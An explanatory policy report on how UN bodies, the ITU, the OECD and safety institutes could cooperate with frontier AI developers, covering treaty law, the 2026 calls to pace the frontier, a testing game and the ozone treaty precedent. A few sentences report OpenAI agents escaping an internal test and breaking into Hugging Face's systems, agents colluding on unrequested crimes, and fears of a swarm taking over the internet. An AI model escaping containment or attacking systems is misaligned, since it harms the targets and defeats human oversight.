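# How global governance bodies can work with frontier AI developers

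## Who the parties are and why they need each other

The most capable AI systems come from a small number of private companies, most of them in the United States and China. People in every country use these systems or live with the effects of others' use, but the companies answer mainly to the governments of the countries where they are based. Since 2023 the United Nations has been building forums where the rest of the world can take part in governing AI. These forums have no models, little technical staff and no authority over any company, so most of what they might achieve depends on cooperation from the companies or their home governments.

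A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that builds such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The definition moves with the technology, and there is no agreed way to measure which models qualify. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, noted that people sometimes use computing power as a proxy because they can measure it, but warned that its link with capability could weaken as algorithms become more efficient. The State of California still used this proxy in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. A state department must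 reassess both definitions every year. Any international agreement that places duties on frontier developers will need a similar threshold so that companies can tell whether those duties apply to them.

An *intergovernmental body* is an organisation that states create and run, such as the UN, its agencies or the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies that does economic research and sets policy standards). A developer's *home state* is the country whose law and government it chiefly answers to. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States. Google DeepMind's home state is less clear, because it is based in London but has an American parent company.

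### Why a treaty does not bind a company

A treaty is a written agreement under international law between states, or between states and international organisations, so companies cannot be parties to one. If ninety governments agreed that every frontier model must pass an independent test, OpenAI would not have to submit its models until the United States, or another country where OpenAI wants to do business, required the test in domestic law.

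The International Court of Justice has treated a state's contract with a foreign company as separate from a treaty with that company's government. In 1933 Iran signed an oil concession with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company after the Council of the League of Nations helped to broker the deal. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the British government took up the company's case. The court could hear it only if the dispute concerned a treaty that Iran had accepted, so Britain argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two states. The court rejected this argument in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952). Britain was not a party to the contract, so neither state had any obligations to the other under it, and the League's help with the negotiations did not change that. Much the same would presumably hold if a UN agency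 signed a testing agreement with Anthropic. The agency and the company might be bound, but the United States would owe nothing under the agreement and could still forbid the company to carry it out.

A company's obligations therefore come either from national law or from commitments it has accepted, in a contract or a looser public pledge. California's law is an example of what a home government can demand. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lets the state pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other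 state agencies, but it does not list any foreign government or international body. A global body can count on seeing only the anonymised summary that the office must send to the legislature every year from 2027.

A government can impose duties on AI developers based in other countries. The European Union has binding testing requirements for general-purpose AI (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), and companies that want European customers have to take them into account. Few other places have a market large enough to try this.

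Pledges are less demanding for everyone. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a political agreement on digital technology from September 2024, governments "call on" technology companies to respect human rights and invite them to endorse the text. The UN's list of endorsers, which gives a country count from the end of 2024, has several hundred organisations, including the security firm Kaspersky and the Japanese IT company NTT Data. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta, whose signatures would be among the most important for the Compact's chapter on AI. Some of these five may have signed since, because the UN planned to seek more endorsements until the end of 2026.

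### What each side holds and lacks

Developers hold nearly everything an overseer would want to look at. They have the models, including unreleased versions, and employ many of the people who understand them. In 2023, Hausenloy and Dennis found safety expertise and computing power concentrated in a few firms, mostly American. The hardware has stayed concentrated since. Camelli and de Mooij, drawing on a 2025 report by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency), write that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such data centres.

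Developers are also the first to learn when something goes wrong. California's reporting deadline sensibly runs from the moment the developer discovers an incident, since often nobody else could have noticed it. Much of what developers learn stays inside the company. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, observes that most AI research and development now happens inside companies, out of public view.

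All 193 UN member states adopted the Compact, while Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that take no part in the other international initiatives on AI governance. They concede that the OECD or the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people it affects. International bodies also already have procedures for setting standards. ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin argues that such standards can turn broad safety commitments into practical requirements.

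Global governance bodies lack staff and money. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support its new AI bodies "within existing resources" and asked donors for the rest. Some of those donations can go through the Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN started in 2023. According to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), donors had committed $8.6 million by March 2026 for all its digital work, from public infrastructure to open-source software. By Hausenloy and Dennis's account, OpenAI spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model, GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Experts are willing to help, and more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats on the UN's new scientific panel. But the panel's members are part-time volunteers, and it doesn't have its own engineers as an AI laboratory does.

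The main thing companies could want from bodies this poor seems to be a way to bind their competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea but did not help fill in the details. A company that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival. It cannot make a rival in another country slow down too, so it needs governments to agree with one another. Companies would also gain from rules that match across borders, because each additional national regime raises compliance costs. People outside a company's home state also had no part in choosing it to write safety rules, however careful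 those rules are.

Developers' conduct so far does not suggest that they feel a strong need for global governance bodies. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of the UN's AI bodies, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies keep asking governments to act together on safety but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. There is some contact through the ITU, which in July 2026 launched an AI for Good Global Commission whose more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. But a seat on a commission requires very little of a company. A developer can train and sell its next model without the UN, while a UN body can learn almost nothing about that model unless the developer or its home state chooses to help.

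### The bodies that exist in December 2026

The UN's two AI bodies originated with the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 to propose options for global governance. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an independent scientific body and a regular policy dialogue. Governments promised both in the Compact. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets out the details and limits both bodies to non-military AI. Three older or narrower organisations work alongside them.

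| Body | Mandate | Members | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (Scientific Panel) | One summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, with thematic briefs as needed; the report may not prescribe policy | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years, at most two of the same nationality or affiliation | None; it works from existing research and has no right to demand data |
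| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Global Dialogue) | A yearly meeting of up to two days to discuss cooperation and share practice | Open to all UN member states; companies, researchers and civil society also take part | None; it ends in a co-chairs' summary and negotiates no rules for companies |
| ITU | Telecommunications, including technical standards; hosts the AI for Good summit | Nearly all states; companies can join as sector members | None directly; its technical standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law |
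| OECD | Economic research and policy standards, including its AI Principles | About 40 mostly high-income states | None; the AI Principles are recommendations |
| International network of safety institutes | Common methods for testing advanced models | Founded in 2024 by nine countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China | None of its own; each institute relies on its national law or on agreements with developers |

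The last column is nearly empty. National institutes in a small network have the best access to models, while the bodies with the widest membership have none. This affects the Scientific Panel most, because its job is to synthesise existing research. If developers do not publish what they know about their strongest models, the Panel has to write about those models without that information. Governments could change the mandates, but Oweke sees only one scheduled occasion for giving the two UN bodies "more teeth", a review in 2027 or 2028.

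The figure to use for the number of governments at the first full Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, is 163. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page gives that number, and the co-chairs' summary lists 163 delegations and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other accounts give higher numbers. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora write of 170 countries, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The higher figures most likely count the countries of everyone present. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), for example, includes academics and company staff among some 4,000 "stakeholders" from more than 170 countries.

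### What the common good means

Cooperation between these parties is supposed to serve the common good, a vague phrase that the Compact makes somewhat more specific. In the Compact, governments commit to govern AI "in the public interest", reduce its risks, help developing countries build their own capacity, and do all this with "full and equal representation of all countries". In practice, this means that people outside the home states should be safe, share in the benefits, and have a say in the decisions.

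A country can have any of these without the others. If American and British institutes tested every new model thoroughly, people in Peru would be safer but would have had no influence over what the testers looked for or how much risk was acceptable. Cheap access to a chatbot benefits a country but leaves it dependent on the supplier. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces a passage in which the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting make a similar point, that access alone is not enough and countries need to build capacity.

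People who work with the UN also disagree about how much of this it should attempt. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would have national governments do whatever they can handle and the UN concentrate on work that crosses borders, such as monitoring AI incidents. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, accepts that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments. She thinks the UN should make sure that other countries are more than a place where others compete over AI.

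### Dates, 2023 to 2026

Guterres convened the advisory body in 2023, and it delivered its final report in 2024. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened on 1 January 2025. The Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 and launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September, four days before California enacted its law on frontier developers. The Panel presented its preliminary report at the first full Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In September 2026 AI was high on the agenda of the Assembly's opening week, and Altman was due to brief the Security Council. On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, which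 will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down after ten years. A new Secretary-General will therefore be in office for the review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

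## Choosing goals that both sides can accept

A developer can ignore a UN body with few consequences, so the body needs goals that benefit the developer, or governments willing to enforce them. Two questions help determine which it needs. Would a developer gain from a goal even if its rivals did nothing? If not, would it at least be better off if every developer took part than if none did?

One set of safety tests that many governments accept would save a developer from repeating the work for each of them, whatever its rivals did. A developer that spends two extra months on testing loses sales if a competitor releases a model in the meantime, but if all developers wait, none falls behind and all run less risk of an accident. Criminal liability for executives would leave developers worse off even if all of them faced it.

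A governance body without powers can invite developers to take part in common tests. To get them to test for longer, it has to convince each developer that the others are doing the same, or find someone to punish those that don't. Criminal liability requires a legislature. How easily a goal can be achieved doesn't show how much it is worth to the public, since companies would readily agree to a common test that every model passes.

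### What each side asked for in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council met to discuss the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI. France convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also spoke. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

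Two days earlier, a group of national leaders had published a joint statement, titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. They ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

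The official list of signatories has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries and the Commission, while *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports 22 countries. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed at publication, so the signatories did not include the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic or any Chinese developer. More leaders may have joined since. Of the signatories, the Commission has the most direct power over these companies, through the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

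The table compares the leaders' text with the four speeches. For the speeches, it relies on Stanciuc, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A dash means that the leaders' text, or these accounts of a speech, contain no specific request on that point.

| Goal | Altman | Amodei | Delangue | Bengio | Leaders' Call |
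|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Global standards for testing for misuse and loss of control | — | Licensing of frontier AI | Mandatory tests before release, with independent evaluators |
| Incident reports | Fast reporting and classification; secure channels for threats | Notices of incidents that matter to global security | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Shared reports of serious incidents |
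| Ban on AI-built biological weapons | — | Yes, as a narrow agreement open to all countries | — | Names catastrophic misuse as a threat, without this specific ban | — |
| Pace | Build only with strong evidence of safety; slow down when needed | Slow down as much as safety requires | — | Companies can slow down now | No limit; states meet when AI crosses thresholds |
| Openness | Secure channels for governments and experts | — | More open-source AI; less development behind closed doors | — | Transparent safety protocols |
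| Who decides | Democratic processes and accountable governments | More than any one company | Control spread across many companies and countries | Rejects the companies' claim that the race binds them | UN members explore a new institution |

Incident reporting has the broadest support. All four speakers and the leaders asked for it, but they differ on who should see the reports. Altman wants governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to exchange information about threats through secure channels. Delangue would make companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, with a much wider community. A global body could start with a common definition of an incident and decide later how much detail each audience gets.

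The developers asked for common testing standards, while the leaders want mandatory tests that outsiders take part in. Amodei's position is closer to the leaders' than it appears in the table. In a June 2026 essay, he proposed mandatory technical testing for frontier models, following the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Only Amodei named a ban on AI-built biological weapons, but it should be the easiest of these goals to agree on. Developers don't make money from such weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits states from developing them. For the same reasons, a ban alone would change little. Its value would depend on tests of whether models refuse to help build these weapons, and on what happens to a model that fails.

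The disagreement about who decides affects global bodies most directly. Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, which leaves open which governments should make them. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first and then approach authoritarian governments. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues in response that risks on this scale extend beyond any one coalition. It proposes giving a body with wider legitimacy the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help lead the work on testing and reporting standards. Developers may well prefer a smaller coalition because they would have fewer governments to satisfy.

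### The calls to slow down

Developers have said more about pace than about any other goal, but it is the one they have committed to least. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work deliberately. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI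 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but didn't say when it should be used. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, called the request vague, and it is, though the vagueness probably helped to get so many signatures. The request was addressed to Washington and doesn't mention the UN. The useful part for a global body is the signatories' claim that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

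Amodei went further on 12 September. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the case for slowing down rests on two developments: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a group of agents cooperating on crimes that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. The essay's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

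1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

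Under this plan, developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. Altman backed the call the same day and also promised to give outside evaluators access. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, doubted that companies with so much money at stake would hold back if they were unsure what their competitors would do.

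Both companies then released new models before the Security Council met eleven days later, ABC News reported. They may have kept their word, because pacing as Amodei defines it allows releases after proper testing. But the public had no agreed standard for judging whether the testing was enough, so almost any release schedule could fit a promise to pace. A body that wants pace as a goal would have to define it by something outsiders can check, such as a minimum testing period or a result a model must reach before training continues.

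By November, Amodei was calling for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The plan is for national legislation, but it is specific enough for an international body to compare with what other governments require.

### When information is enough, and when it takes a penalty

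A simple game shows why it matters what developers stand to gain by not cooperating. Two developers each have a new model ready. Each can test it fully or ship it early, and must choose before learning what the other has done. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better overall result for the developer, counting revenue, reputation and the risk of a serious accident.

| A developer's payoff | Rival tests fully | Rival ships early |
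|---|---|---|
| It tests fully | 4 | 0 |
| It ships early | 3 in one version, 5 in the other | 2 |

Suppose that shipping alone is worth 3, perhaps because customers distrust an untested model or an accident would hurt the company badly. Let p be the probability that the rival tests. Testing is then worth 4p on average, and shipping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, and above that testing is better. A developer that puts the chance at one-half will ship, because it expects 2.5 from shipping and 2 from testing. A trusted inspector could change that decision without threatening anyone, by raising the developer's estimate to nine-tenths, which makes testing worth 3.6 and shipping 2.9.

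Now suppose that shipping alone is worth 5, because the first company to market takes most of the customers. Shipping is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. That is more than the 4p from testing for every value of p, so no information about the rival would make testing the better choice. Both developers ship and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties whose separate best choices leave both worse off.

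A penalty for shipping early changes the result. With a penalty of 1, a developer that ships alone gets 4, the same as it would get by testing alongside its rival. Mutual testing is now stable, but any doubt that the rival will test makes shipping the better choice. With a penalty of 2, a developer that ships gets 3 if its rival tests and 0 if it does not, so testing is at least as good whatever the rival does. Between these two values, a weaker penalty can still be enough if each developer trusts the other more to test. At 1.5, for example, a developer needs to be only 50% sure that its rival is testing.

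Deterrence depends on the penalty a developer expects, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch one early release in four, the fine must be 8 to deter as much as a guaranteed penalty of 2. Good verification therefore helps in both versions of the game, because it builds trust in one and makes punishment credible in the other.

People in the industry disagree about which version of the race they are in. The July signatories described the harsher one, which is close to the prisoner's dilemma. Altman told the Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down alone before. According to Berkowitz, OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Bengio also rejected the idea of a race that nobody can leave, but he used the point to criticize the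 companies. They had said they would slow down if they could, and he answered, "They can." A single delay is weak evidence of what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. Anyone designing a governance body should probably plan for the harsher version, because penalties would also work in the milder one, while information alone would fail in the harsher one.

Global bodies have no penalties of their own, so they would have to rely on governments to impose them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors financial regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them up. This objection is right if the payoff from shipping alone is 5, but if it is 3, evaluators everyone trusts might be enough.

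The real situation also has more than two players. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop, each able to verify that the others had done so. Even one capable developer outside the arrangement could again tempt the others to ship.

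### Those who want more, and those who want less

Some critics think it is wrong to start by looking for goals that developers can accept. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports a call by more than 60 organisations and experts to halt frontier AI worldwide. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the leaders' Call but wanted much more. He wants, among other things, licences required before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to AI that improves itself. Under his proposals, countries would also close their markets to companies that failed basic safety requirements.

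The best argument against requiring developers' consent comes from their own warnings. If a company's product might endanger humanity, it is strange to make controlling it depend on the company's consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to raise safety standards pushes others to race too, towards a standard that is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits.

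A moratorium would cost developers money even if every one of them obeyed it, so it depends almost entirely on governments. The developers' two most important home states did not sign even the leaders' milder Call, and President Trump told the UN the day before the Council met that the United States rejects global regulation of AI. A global body therefore has little chance of delivering a moratorium soon, but it could prepare for one by working out how to verify a halt.

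Others think the fear itself is exaggerated. Delangue, whose company had just suffered the attack, warned the Council against science-fiction imagery and against talking about AI systems as if they were people. Delangue considers an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else the greater danger. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes the dangers of an unregulated race seriously but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed rules to slow it.

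A leading company can have a selfish reason to support rules that protect the public, such as testing standards that might also burden its smaller competitors. A global body can reduce the risk of favoring leading companies by setting duties according to what a model can do, and by letting companies that did not propose a rule comment on its costs. It can also start work before settling how likely catastrophe is. Delangue and Bengio, for example, disagree about a good deal, but both want companies to disclose incidents.

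### How the ozone treaty won over the chemical industry

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is the best-known case of an industry coming to support global limits on its own product. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence for years and fought regulation. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the search around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a replacement.

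In September 1986 an American alliance of CFC producers and users endorsed international limits, and DuPont did so soon afterwards. The science had become harder to dismiss after British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. The US government was also under legal pressure to regulate. American producers feared rules that would bind them but not their European competitors, so if limits were coming, they wanted them to be global. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes.

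At the time of the treaty, most of these substitutes were not yet on sale. DuPont had said it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market. Governments then agreed to freeze CFC consumption and halve it by the end of the 1990s, so companies could expect demand for substitutes. Even so, in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut. Later that month, after an international scientific review found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

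Trade measures discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later restrictions covered exports to non-members and goods containing CFCs. A country that refused to join could therefore lose both customers and supplies. In terms of the game, the trade measures lowered the payoff from shipping alone, and the substitutes raised the payoff from complying together.

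AI developers have less reason to follow DuPont's example. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no safer substitute for them to sell if those models were banned. The nearest equivalent to DuPont is a developer with better safety methods than its competitors, which would gain if everyone had to meet a high standard. European producers suspected that DuPont supported limits because it was ahead on substitutes, much as Palihapitiya now suspects Anthropic. They may have been right about the motive, but the limits still protected the ozone layer. Trade measures would also be harder to apply to AI, because customs officers can stop a tank of CFCs, while anyone with a copy of a model's files can send them across a border in minutes. Shutting a developer out of a large market, as Aguirre proposes, would be a closer equivalent.

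The Protocol's expert panels are easier to imitate. Governments wanted to know how quickly each use of CFCs could end, and most of the people who knew worked in industry. From 1989, engineers from companies served alongside government and academic experts on the panel that assessed technology and costs, and on its specialist committees for uses such as refrigeration and solvents. They served as individuals and advised on what was technically possible, while governments decided the limits. It helped that many of them came from companies that bought CFCs and had no reason to defend the producers' sales. An electronics manufacturer, for example, could find that it cleaned circuit boards just as well without CFC solvents. Governments used the panels' findings when they tightened the schedule, first to a full phase-out by 2000 and then, for rich countries, by 1996. A panel on AI testing could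 include engineers from banks, hospitals and software companies that depend on frontier models, since they know how much damage failures do and have no model of their own to protect.

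## Choosing the kind of international body

A panel like the ozone treaty's can tell governments what is technically possible, but it can't inspect a data centre, supply AI to countries that have none, or do its own safety research. Researchers and companies have proposed other international bodies for these jobs. The proposals differ most in what the bodies would need from developers, which might be information, access to models, staff, money or the models' *weights*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer and remove its safeguards, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' weights secret.

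### The main proposals

Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted eight governance tasks, from safety research to control over chips, into four kinds of body. A scientific commission would assess what experts know. A governance organisation would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A collaborative would spread access to advanced AI, and a joint safety project would work to make it safer. They left open whether new or existing bodies should take on these roles.

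Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and found seven institutional models. Five largely overlap with Ho and colleagues' four: scientific consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, joint research, and distribution of benefits. The other two are political consensus-building, which the Global Dialogue already attempts, and emergency response, which is similar to what the leaders asked for in their Call of September 2026.

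*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that would build on one another. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then align these national rules and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed the checks. Finally, the US government, its allies and leading companies could train frontier models together.

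Two proposals from 2026 respond to more recent politics. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in May that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He spoke hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping. In July, *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, by Chesterman and Hall (2026), both former members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, called for an independent international AI agency.

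The table shows what each body would do and need. The proposals are often vague about what developers would hand over, so several entries in the last column are inferences from the work the body would do.

| Design | What it would do | What it would need from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission (Ho and colleagues) | Assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Information, especially unpublished test results; some staff time |
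| Governance organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | Information; model access if it monitors |
| Collaborative for access (Ho and colleagues) | Buy or develop advanced AI for countries that lack it | Affordable model access; possibly weights |
| Joint safety project (Ho and colleagues) | Research how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse | Model access, weights for some research, and staff |
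| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Set standards, monitor and inspect, promote benefit sharing | Information, model access and entry to data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Keep advanced chips from countries that fail the agency's checks | Information on where chips go, mostly from chip makers and cloud companies |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Train frontier models jointly under US leadership | Staff, money and expertise; eventually the companies' separate frontier projects |
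| International AI agency (Chesterman and Hall) | Maintain evidence, support common standards, help governments regulate, host a forum for risk information | Information; model access, probably through safety institutes |
| US-led body (OpenAI) | Agree standards, analyse capabilities and risks, supply technology to members | Model access for testers; models to supply |

Every design needs information from developers, who would give up much less by sharing it than by sharing model weights. Only the allied partnership clearly depends on developers' money. Governments or donors would have to fund the others.

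### Getting knowledge out of the companies

A scientific commission asks the least of developers, and one already exists, the Scientific Panel. Its weakness is the limited supply of research for it to assess. Ho and colleagues point out that one recent assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023 there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. Such research is also harder to produce than climate research. Climate scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission, but companies restrict the data that researchers need to study digital technologies, as Bak-Coleman and others note in an argument that Maas and Villalobos review.

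Politics is the other danger. Governments approve the IPCC's key summaries line by line. This gives the text authority, and climate science is mature enough to limit how far governments can distort it. AI has no comparable settled findings, so Ho and colleagues think a commission with broad political representation might fail to reach a useful consensus, and a smaller, less formal panel might work better. The UN's Scientific Panel is a compromise, because its members come from around the world but don't represent their governments.

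A joint safety project would produce research instead of summarising it. Ho and colleagues imagine one on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and would obtain models through agreements with leading developers. Those agreements would be hard to get because a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it.

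How much access the project needs depends on the research. To design tests for dangerous capabilities, researchers can send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. To study how a model works internally, they need its weights, though Ho and colleagues think older models may be enough. Using older models is a sensible compromise for developing methods, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the newest model has a problem that earlier ones lacked, which is probably what governments most want to know. Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access, which may make agreements easier, but a company can let a few evaluators into its offices without giving its best model to an international laboratory.

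The project would also compete for safety researchers, and could draw them away from the systems they study, where they may do their best work. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, so that researchers could keep a post at a company. Hausenloy and Dennis worry that putting safety research in one place could slow it down. They also note that a research laboratory doesn't govern anyone, so a government that wants developers to follow rules will also need something else.

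### Spreading access without spreading danger

A collaborative would serve countries that AI companies neglect. Commercial models may work badly in those countries' languages or cost too much, and developers may not allow the deeper access that local programmers need to adapt the models. Ho and colleagues cite Gavi, the vaccine alliance, as one precedent. Gavi funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for poor countries, and a collaborative could negotiate similar contracts with AI developers.

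A vaccine does one thing, however, while a frontier model that helps a hospital may also help someone attack the hospital's computers. If the collaborative distributed weights, it could not take them back. Access through the developer's servers is safer because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. American developers already complain that Chinese companies use the outputs of leading American models to build rivals at a fraction of the cost and with fewer guardrails, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal (2026).

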